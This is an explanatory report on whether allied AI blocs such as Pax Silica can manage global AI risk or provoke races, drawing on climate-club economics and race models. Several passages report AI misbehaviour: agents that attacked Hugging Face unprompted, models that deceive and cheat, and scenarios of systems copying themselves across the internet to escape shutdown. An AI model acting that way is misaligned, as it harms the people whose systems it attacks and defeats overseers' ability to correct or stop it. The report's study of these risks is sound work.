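# Bloc-based governance of AI: can groups of allied states manage global risk, or do they race each other?

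## What is an AI bloc, and what is it supposed to manage?

AI governance is the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Governments now settle much of it within groups of aligned states rather than in talks among all states. An AI bloc is a group of states that coordinate AI policy, supply or access among themselves and treat outsiders differently. Its boundary is the set of rules on which chips, manufacturing equipment, minerals, models, data or information may pass between members and outsiders. States that sign shared principles without changing how they treat outsiders are not a bloc in this sense, and neither is a single large country with strict export laws.

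The term "AI bloc" is recent. In spring 2026 the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House (2026) still described "politically aligned AI blocs" as something that might emerge over time. States have since made some progress towards forming them, in three ways.

One route is control of supply, where states pool their hold over things that AI developers must buy. The American-led coalition Pax Silica works this way: on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners declared the protection of AI supply chains a shared endeavour, in a text that Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. (The declaration speaks of "Super Intelligence". As The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains, that has been Washington's official name for AI since an executive order by President Trump; it implies nothing about machines outdoing people.)

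States can also form a bloc by adopting common laws for a shared market, which any firm selling there must follow. The European Union does this with its AI Act. But differing AI laws don't necessarily divide the world into blocs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* lists the EU, China, individual American states and dozens of other countries as making incompatible AI rules, and most of these are single governments legislating for themselves.

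The remaining route is membership of an organisation. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*. WAICO fits the definition most loosely, because any sovereign state may join and it has no binding standards yet, so members still differ little from outsiders. The routes also overlap. The EU, a bloc built on law, joined one built on supply when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

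Groups like these have formed where worldwide agreement stalled. A separate analysis by Chatham House attributes the deadlock to the two leading powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential models to outsiders. The United Nations works by consensus, so its texts tend towards what the most reluctant member will sign.

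### Chips, models and where governments can intervene

A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that compute matters because deep learning, the dominant method, performs steadily better with more data and computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as more capable ones appear.

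Many frontier developers keep their models' weights, or parameters, on their own servers and sell access, which they can later withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with enough compute can then download, run and retrain the model, and nobody can recall it.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending a product or technology abroad. The government may refuse the licence or grant it with conditions, as Washington did when it allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China. These controls are effective in the chip trade because so few firms can make the advanced products. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the finest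 patterns. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats ASML as the bottleneck of the whole trade.

A handful of governments can deny advanced chips to almost anyone if they act together, for reasons that are more economic than legal. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and the know-how takes decades of production to build up. Lithography machines have so few buyers that a second maker would struggle to earn back the cost of catching up. According to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of advanced chips and manufacturing equipment to China.

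China has the advantage in minerals. In 2024 it mined 69.2 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals important to electronics, while the United States mined 11.5 percent, according to the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs.

AI models are harder to restrict than the machines used to make AI hardware. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that policy can isolate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for Washington's bloc and Beijing's to separate completely. An advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs specialist engineers to keep it running, whereas a model's weights can be copied as a file.

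### Risks that cross borders

**Loss of control.** An AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend and resist correction. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rendall and colleagues argue that systems already break rules in this way, citing the investigations into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worry most about superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, which could copy itself across the internet until no single government could switch it off.

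It is unclear how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, forty percent of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

One bloc could contain a loss of control over AI only if it included every developer able to cause one. The United States and China both lead the field, so no existing bloc comes close. The task would not get easier with time. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people), and better algorithms may in the long run let developers build it with widely available hardware. The risk to everyone then depends on the least cautious project, a problem that theorists call the unilateralist's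 curse. A bloc acting alone can make its own developers more careful and, for a while, use chip controls to limit the number of others.

**Cyber and biological attack.** Even when a model works as intended, a user might use it to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) observes that once capable systems run on consumer hardware and offensive cyber operations need only modest infrastructure, small groups can pose threats that only states used to pose. He concludes that defence should be spread across many institutions rather than rest on a bargain between two powers.

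A bloc can restrict who uses its own frontier models, repair its own software and supervise its own laboratories. But it cannot stop an attacker who downloads an open-weight model from outside the bloc, and a contagious pathogen would reach both members and outsiders. A bloc therefore cannot contain the threat, though it can partly defend itself, probably better against cyberattacks than against disease.

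AI could cause a military accident if an automated system misread a sensor, or if commanders trusted a faulty recommendation during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that automation leaves less time for decisions, and that a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several governments have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They add that governments can count missiles but can't measure AI capability in the same way, so two sides might each go to war expecting to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because its status is already disputed and it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

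The political scientist James Fearon is less worried about one such scenario, a disarming strike on nuclear forces, because he expects countermeasures to hold up even against superintelligence. But a state that fears such a strike could still react to a false alarm, even if no one is able to disarm it. A bloc can keep people in charge of its own weapons, but it remains exposed to the other side's mistakes unless the two reach some arrangement to reduce them.

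A **race** is competition in which developers or states accept more risk to be first or to avoid falling behind. It is more a cause of the other dangers than a separate danger. Advanced AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so a developer who fears a rival has a reason to cut testing short. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang imagine officials tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to lag behind a rival.

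If a law requires every firm to run the same tests, no firm loses ground to another by running them. A bloc can extend that law across several countries, but the law does not bind rivals outside the bloc, and the divide between members and outsiders may make those rivals race harder.

### Two hypotheses and how to test them

According to the stepping-stone hypothesis, forming an AI bloc leaves the world safer than it would otherwise be. The boundary between members and outsiders secures a lead, meaning the gap in capability or in months between the front-runner and its nearest rival. Members use part of that lead for safety work, and they enforce common rules on their developers. Later the bloc widens by admitting outsiders or making agreements with them. Every step is necessary. If nobody uses the lead for safety, the bloc has only developed AI faster, and if the bloc never widens, the risk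 of a military accident between rivals stays the same.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of it for extra safety work and then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he took for granted that China would not attack before the lead became decisive and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead.

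*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a US-led partnership with allies would alarm adversaries less than a purely American project, and could share some safety evidence with them, such as risk assessments done before a training run. But the paper also predicts that the American government would remain the primary decision-maker, with allies notified or consulted. That weakens the reassurance to rivals, because the allies would have no vote.

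According to the hardening hypothesis, forming an AI bloc makes the world more dangerous. Outsiders see their exclusion as a threat and respond by building their own supply chains, rules and partnerships, and both sides then develop AI faster and test it less. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a belief that the winner takes everything could lead to a headlong, unmanaged race.

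Diplomacy may also suffer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that great-power rivalry reduces ambitious proposals to minimal pledges. Its example is the G7's reporting scheme for advanced models, which is voluntary so that no member holds back its own industry. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects to exclusive rules made by "small cliques" and would give a UN scientific panel the coordinating role.

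Blocs may also matter less than either hypothesis implies. Turbov's project examined 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies over a decade. The researchers expected splits along geopolitical lines but found the bodies converging on aims such as accountability, data protection and help for workers. This suggests the world is not dividing on every question. It is weak evidence about races, because policy documents show what institutions say they support, and a government can favour accountability while its companies rush to release a frontier model.

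Nobody can observe the world without the bloc, so the evidence has to come from narrower questions.

| Question | Favours the stepping-stone hypothesis | Favours the hardening hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the boundary lengthen the lead? | The rival falls further behind and stays there | The rival builds substitutes and closes the gap |
| How do members use the lead? | Their developers test longer or delay releases | Their developers use it to go faster |
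| What happens to safety rules inside? | Members adopt binding duties and enforce them | Members weaken or postpone duties and cite the rival |
| How does the rival respond? | Its spending and secrecy follow earlier plans | Both rise after new restrictions, with the restrictions as the stated reason |
| Does the bloc widen? | Rivals accept shared rules, checks or warning lines | Only friends join, and outsiders form a counter-group |

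The size of the American lead over China in AI is hard to measure even with good data. In *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Yurieva puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, but cautions that private investment probably understates China's total because it leaves out state funds. Chatham House, counting differently, put China's AI investment for the same year at $98 billion and American private investment at $110 billion. The size of the gap depends on the counting method, and money is only an input to capability.

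The timing of China's AI policy makes its response to US chip controls hard to identify. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, describes that policy as consistent since the national AI plan of 2017. Washington introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022. Chinese investment after that date is therefore not in itself evidence of a reaction, but a change of pace or direction that the 2017 plan does not explain would be.

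Yurieva reports that Pax Silica had 24 signatories by June 2026, but recruiting more friendly states does not widen a bloc in the sense that the stepping-stone hypothesis requires. The hypothesis requires a state outside the group of allies to accept some common rule. A bloc's effects may also change over time, since the same chip control could hold a rival back for several years and push it to build the industry that later ends the bloc's lead.

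## Why coordinate AI policy among allies first?

Advocates of an allied bloc argue that governments could set one up now, and that a wider agreement might grow out of it. They seldom claim that a bloc is better than a worldwide agreement.

The simplest argument for starting with allies is speed, because fewer governments have fewer demands to reconcile. The evidence from AI is thin, however. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, both joined the American-led Pax Silica framework within 48 hours in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges critics' complaint that the framework binds nobody, and governments can sign quickly when signing commits them to little. Allied coordination on chip export controls is a better example, since those controls cost exporters sales.

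Allies can also check one another more easily because many of them already share intelligence. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes three ways members of an AI agreement might catch a government that fails to enforce the rules. A central organisation could send experts to inspect, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Members could assess each other, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force to check compliance with standards against money laundering. The most powerful members could also use their own intelligence services. O'Keefe acknowledges that a government may go easy on its leading companies for the sake of national security, and that it may be even harder to make a government regulate the AI systems it builds for itself. An ally that notices may also keep quiet if it depends on the offender for its defence.

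Allies also control the chokepoints of the chip trade, as long as they act together. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Bean, a fellow at the research group ORF America, argues that countries also need partners for minerals, cables and electricity, because not even the United States can secure everything that AI needs by itself.

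States that control the supply of a good, such as advanced chips, can withhold it from states that refuse their rules. The United States tried this with the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its final days. The rule split the world into three groups and let only a small set of close allies buy advanced chips with almost no restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration soon moved to repeal it. The rule mainly rewarded close ties to Washington. A bloc that wanted to reward safety would have to offer chips to states that agree to regulate AI.

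For global risk, the most important argument is that a bloc safely ahead has time to slow down and study its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models could barely act on their own and studying them would have revealed little about how to control stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American developer that would also benefit from chip restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

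A bloc that wants to stay ahead can delay by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If the rival is eight months behind, the bloc can delay by almost eight months, or by much less if the rival can steal or copy its models. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts this limit. In a January 2026 essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, Amodei put China several years behind the United States in the ability to produce frontier chips in quantity. It doesn't follow that Chinese models are several years behind.

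Some supporters of a lead also believe that even a small one would grow until nobody could catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out their reasoning: once AI systems can do AI research, the front-runner improves faster than everyone behind it. A government that believed this would be eager to seek a lead but reluctant to give up even a month of it for testing.

### How a club changes a state's choice

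Even if the allies agreed that everyone should test frontier models thoroughly, each would prefer that the others do the testing. Testing delays products and uses expensive compute, while the protection reaches every country, including those that did no testing. Economists call taking such a benefit without contributing "free-riding".

A well-known account of how a group can overcome free-riding comes from climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from the principle that no state has to join a treaty against its will, and works out how much each country would do about climate change if it considered only itself. In his simplest model, a country acting alone chooses a carbon price (a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide) by this rule:

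carbon price = the country's share of world output × the damage one ton does worldwide

A country with a tenth of world output suffers a tenth of the damage, so it sets its carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. A world of ten such countries would make only a tenth of the effort it should. With countries of their real sizes, Nordhaus estimates that share at about 12 percent.

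A treaty without penalties improves on this only slightly. Two countries gain by cooperating, because each then considers the damage its emissions do to both. But every new member pushes the agreed carbon price further above what any member would choose for itself, which makes leaving more attractive. If a country leaves, the remaining members still cut emissions, though a little less than before, and it benefits at their expense. In Nordhaus's model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable, however many countries there are.

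His remedy is a club, a group that gives benefits to members and withholds them from outsiders. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. The tariff penalizes outsiders through trade, where states already have a lot to lose. If members instead punished a defector by polluting more, they would harm themselves too.

Nordhaus illustrates the effect with the United States' decision whether to join the club. The club's carbon price is $25 a ton, and the other high-income countries have already joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year, at 2011 prices.

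| | US joins | US stays out | Difference if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 | +3.4 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
| Effect of a 4 percent tariff on trade | +36.7 | −15.6 | +52.3 |
| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend an extra $11.6 billion to avoid $3.4 billion of damage, so it stays out. The tariff turns joining from a loss of $8.2 billion into a gain of $44.1 billion. Most of the change comes from what the United States earns by charging the tariff to others, and less than a third comes from not having to pay it.

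Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and found that a club with demanding rules needs a heavy penalty. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring everyone in, because many regions found it cheaper to accept the penalty than to follow the rules.

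An AI bloc would mostly withhold chips instead of taxing imports. One advantage over a tariff is that a country can pay a carbon tariff and keep polluting, but it will struggle to build a dangerous frontier model without advanced chips. However, members profit from a tariff and lose sales when they refuse to export chips, so each has a reason to cheat. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would amend trade law to forbid it, but China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

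A rival supplier creates a further problem. Suppose a bloc's safety rules would cost a country $10 billion a year and bring it only $3 billion in added safety, since most of the protection goes to other countries. The country would lose $7 billion by adopting the rules, so it refuses. If membership also brings access to chips worth $12 billion, the country gains $5 billion by joining. But if another bloc sells it chips worth $8 billion and asks for no safety rules, membership adds only $4 billion in chips, and joining leaves the country $3 billion worse off than staying out. The first bloc must then relax its rules, offer more, or do without the country.

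### Certification, Chips for Peace and a network of laboratories

The AI proposal closest to Nordhaus's club is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and others. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions whose regulation met common standards, and each state would supervise its own companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Any state that met the standards could join, even if it was not a democracy or an American ally, so the group could grow one state at a time.

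An import ban of this kind would be hard to enforce. Customs officers cannot tell from inspecting a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. The ban would also be hard to apply to the United States and China, the states that matter most, because few countries could do without trade with either. And since the plan covers only civilian AI, military projects would be exempt.

O'Keefe's 2024 proposal centres on America's democratic allies because they control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but it would open membership to most states willing to accept three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, following common standards for models with dangerous capabilities and each deciding how to regulate the rest. They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also cooperate to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems,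 through chip controls, limits on cloud computing and better security for model weights. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

The second commitment sets Chips for Peace apart from a group that only controls exports. O'Keefe suggests that recipients might choose among cheap access to models, dedicated computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, and cash. He also warns that a country could accept chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them, so the bloc would do better to share things it can switch off.

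Another weakness of benefit-sharing is that payments between members tend to break coalitions apart, which is why Nordhaus left them out of his club. If three countries decide by majority how to share 300 units, they might start with 100 each, but two of them can vote for 110, 110 and 80. The country left with 80 can then offer one of the others a better split, and so on without end. A bloc that bargains over shares of compute could have the same problem. Fixed sharing rules would help, though O'Keefe expects states' needs to differ and doubts that one formula would suit them all.

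The main objection to Chips for Peace, which O'Keefe raises himself, is that expulsion would lose much of its force if China built an independent chip industry. He concludes that the agreement would then be seriously weakened unless it admitted China, and he leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. Chips for Peace is therefore one of the few allied proposals with a plausible route to including the main rival, although it would admit China because exclusion had failed.

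Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, was more concerned with who should do the most dangerous research. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories, governed jointly by several democracies, to work on making powerful AI safe and on defences against systems that escape control or fall into the wrong hands. He preferred several laboratories to one so that a single accident, or a single group seizing control, would do less damage. Outsiders would benefit from the protection without having a say in the research. Bengio also wanted treaties, which would be the way to widen the arrangement.

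Laboratories that defend against powerful AI probably need powerful AI themselves. A government outside the network would find it hard to tell such a programme from a weapons project, and might start its own weapons project in response. The labs Bengio proposed could then provoke the competition he wanted to prevent, unless outsiders could inspect them. No group of governments has built the network. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that pursues some of the same safety research without the backing of a coalition of states.

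### The entente and Tegmark's reply

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed the most ambitious version of an allied bloc, which he called an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. The remaining adversaries would eventually be isolated, and could have the same benefits if they gave up competing with the democracies. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

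Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had suggested similar terms a few months earlier. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his proposal that Washington offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a non-proliferation regime. Because the offer would come when China could no longer refuse it, a Chinese government that foresaw this would have strong reason to speed up, or to sabotage American projects, while it still could. Aschenbrenner knew of this danger and hoped that an early enough offer would avert a last-ditch attack.

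Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the plan rests on the mistaken assumption that the winner would end up better off than the loser, as in an arms race. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the entente a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tegmark argues that if the West races to build AGI, China will do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, because current methods mostly train a model not to say harmful things rather than giving it harmless goals. The first AGI will therefore probably escape control, and it will matter little which side built it.

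The argument depends mostly on the claim about control, which rests largely on Tegmark's judgement of a field in which his group has worked since 2017. Amodei agrees that losing control is possible but expects to avoid it. The value of a lead depends largely on how long a solution would take. If developers could learn to control AGI with one more year of work, a one-year lead would be valuable because the bloc could use it for that work. If they need twenty years, no realistic lead is long enough, and trying to gain one brings the danger closer.

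A reader commenting on Tegmark's post identifies another source of disagreement. Amodei fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent, so he sees a Chinese victory as a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who thinks permanent dictatorship is less likely than losing control of AI will see less reason to race.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific tasks. Each country would adopt binding safety standards for its own sake, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI developers would have to give regulators a numerical guarantee of safety before going ahead, much as jet engine makers must prove a very low failure rate. The United States and China would then harmonise their rules and together press the rest of the world to follow.

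Tegmark's plan can start without a club of states, because he denies that free-riding is the problem. If an uncontrollable AGI would overthrow the government that built it, that government doesn't need the threat of a tariff to stop building one. But governments have to believe him. A government that expects to keep control of its AGI sees an advantage in building it first, and Tegmark's national standards would hold it back only if its rival's standards were equally strict and it could verify them.

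Tegmark has not softened his view. He has since described a group within the AI safety community who think superintelligence is inevitable and would therefore rather their own side built it.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei, by contrast, has changed his position considerably. In January 2026 he added a warning that democracies should use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had turned this warning into a condition for joining a coalition. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another against attacks that use AI, but they would also have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first, then any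 country prepared to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world.

In September he called for developers to slow down. Two things had convinced him, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps:

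- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

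Amodei has dropped "scaling quickly", which was central to the entente. He now accepts that developers are building capable systems faster than they can make them safe, which concedes a good part of Tegmark's case. He still wants the democracies to lead, but whereas in 2024 the lead was meant to bring military superiority, in 2026 it determines how far they can slow down. He therefore still wants to restrict China's access to chips, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

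Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never says how large the lead must be, in which capabilities or for how long. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants the United States to have. An early answer came within two days of the publication of Amodei's essay, when China's commerce ministry attacked his call for Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

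A public rebuke is easy to make and is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. Still, Amodei's third step needs Chinese cooperation, and he offers China little reason to give it. Under his plan, China would slow down while remaining behind. It could not easily join the coalition instead, because its leaders would probably read the conditions on repression as a demand to change their system of government. Chips for Peace would require less of China on this point, since O'Keefe's three commitments concern AI safety, shared benefits and proliferation, and do not cover how a member governs its own people.

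The US government may be the more immediate obstacle. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination in his second step is legally difficult and would require government support. President Trump opposes slowing down because, as Kumari quotes him, "whoever wins AI wins".

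## What do models of races predict when states form blocs?

A boundary may lengthen a bloc's lead but also provoke its rival. Political scientists and economists have studied this trade-off with simple models. These models can show under what conditions a boundary would make a race safer, and how easily it could make the race more dangerous, but they cannot forecast what Beijing will do.

### The security dilemma

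The security dilemma can draw states into an arms race even when they want only to keep what they have. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) traces this to the lack of a world government, which leaves each state to protect itself. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The British saw the growing German fleet as aimed at them and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

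The security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when outsiders cannot tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state that builds them becomes safer without threatening its neighbours. Tanks can be used for both attack and defence, so neighbours cannot tell from them which the state intends. Jervis combines the two conditions as follows.

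| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell defensive steps from offensive ones | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | Milder: a state gains more safety than its neighbours lose |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

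Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous combination. Trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender, but leaders believed that attack had a large advantage, so each side hurried to mobilise first.

Advanced chips belong in the top row of the table because the same processor can train a model that reads medical scans or one that picks military targets, and a rival cannot tell from a shipment which it will be. Frontier models are just as hard to classify, since a model that finds software flaws can help one user repair them and another break in. A few measures are closer to forts: a bloc that guards its model weights against theft, repairs its own software and tests its models before release becomes safer without depriving outsiders of anything. Export controls deny outsiders chips, and a Chinese official cannot confirm that Washington wants only to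 keep those chips out of weapons.

It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. But a government that expects the first country with superintelligence to win everything will act as if attack had the advantage, as the generals of 1914 did.

Jervis's analysis of alliances partly supports both sides of the argument about blocs. When leaders expect wars to be short and decisive, they recruit allies in advance, which tends to divide states into two camps and raises the tension between them. But a coalition of rough equals seldom sets out to conquer anyone, because its members would quarrel over the gains. A rival might therefore fear such a coalition less than it would fear one great power. Rivals have less reason to be reassured by Pax Silica, because the United States dominates it.

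He also explains why a lead can make a race less intense. A state that could survive being cheated doesn't have to react to every rumour, and can wait to see what the other side does. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme argued that the United States was secure enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. But if a state is secure because it is much stronger than everyone else, it can also use that strength against them, and they will arm in response. For example, China could become more anxious if the United States had such a lead.

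### Would both sides prefer to hold back?

Jervis describes two games that a pair of wary states might be playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a stag hunt, each hunter would rather help the others catch a stag, but chases a rabbit if he suspects the others will.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security by this formula:

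security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The positive number ψ (psi) represents the strength of the rivalry. In the model, safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country cuts it to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster and therefore no penalty for cutting safety.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that states want above all to survive and that racing to superintelligence threatens their survival. Neither side then has a reason to race if the other holds back, or to hold back if the other races. This is the stag hunt again, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that the incentives favour cooperation, provided the leading nations come to understand the risks.

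If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, both are already racing, and a boundary can do little to make them less cooperative. If they are in a stag hunt, a boundary could do serious damage, because a government that would have held back might take the restrictions as a sign that the other side had decided to race. Detection also matters because, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that breaks an agreement has roughly an even chance of winning the resulting race if others notice quickly, and a much better chance if it can build up a lead unseen.

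Each of these recent papers models a contest between two sides, so a bloc can appear only as a single player. The models therefore cannot show why allies join a bloc, or what happens if some members want to slow down and others do not. Nordhaus's model of climate clubs explains who joins but does not include a race.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that shows exactly how a lead and hostility work against each other. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

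- Each team has a fixed level of capability, c.
- Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works.

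Enmity, e, is how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The leader would like to be completely safe, but if it is too careful the other team can overtake it by taking more risk. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as

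s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the second team to overtake:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues state this result without showing the algebra. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) obtains the same formula as a special case of a more general model.

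A longer lead raises the leader's safety, and greater enmity lowers it. A boundary around a bloc could easily increase both the lead and the enmity. In the following example, it doubles the lead but also makes the two sides as hostile as the model allows.

| | Without the boundary | With the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, Δ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Enmity, e | 0.4 | 1 |
| Leader's safety, Δ/e | 0.5 | 0.4 |
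| Chance of disaster | 50% | 60% |

Without the boundary, the second team can win with a safety level of about 0.3 or stay behind and expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With the boundary, the bloc's lead is twice as large and the second team has to give up more safety to win. But staying behind is now worth nothing to it, so it would accept almost any risk. To keep it from trying, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4, which leaves the world in more danger than before.

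These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured enmity between states on a scale from 0 to 1, and the length of the American lead is disputed. The example shows only that a longer lead does not guarantee a safer race.

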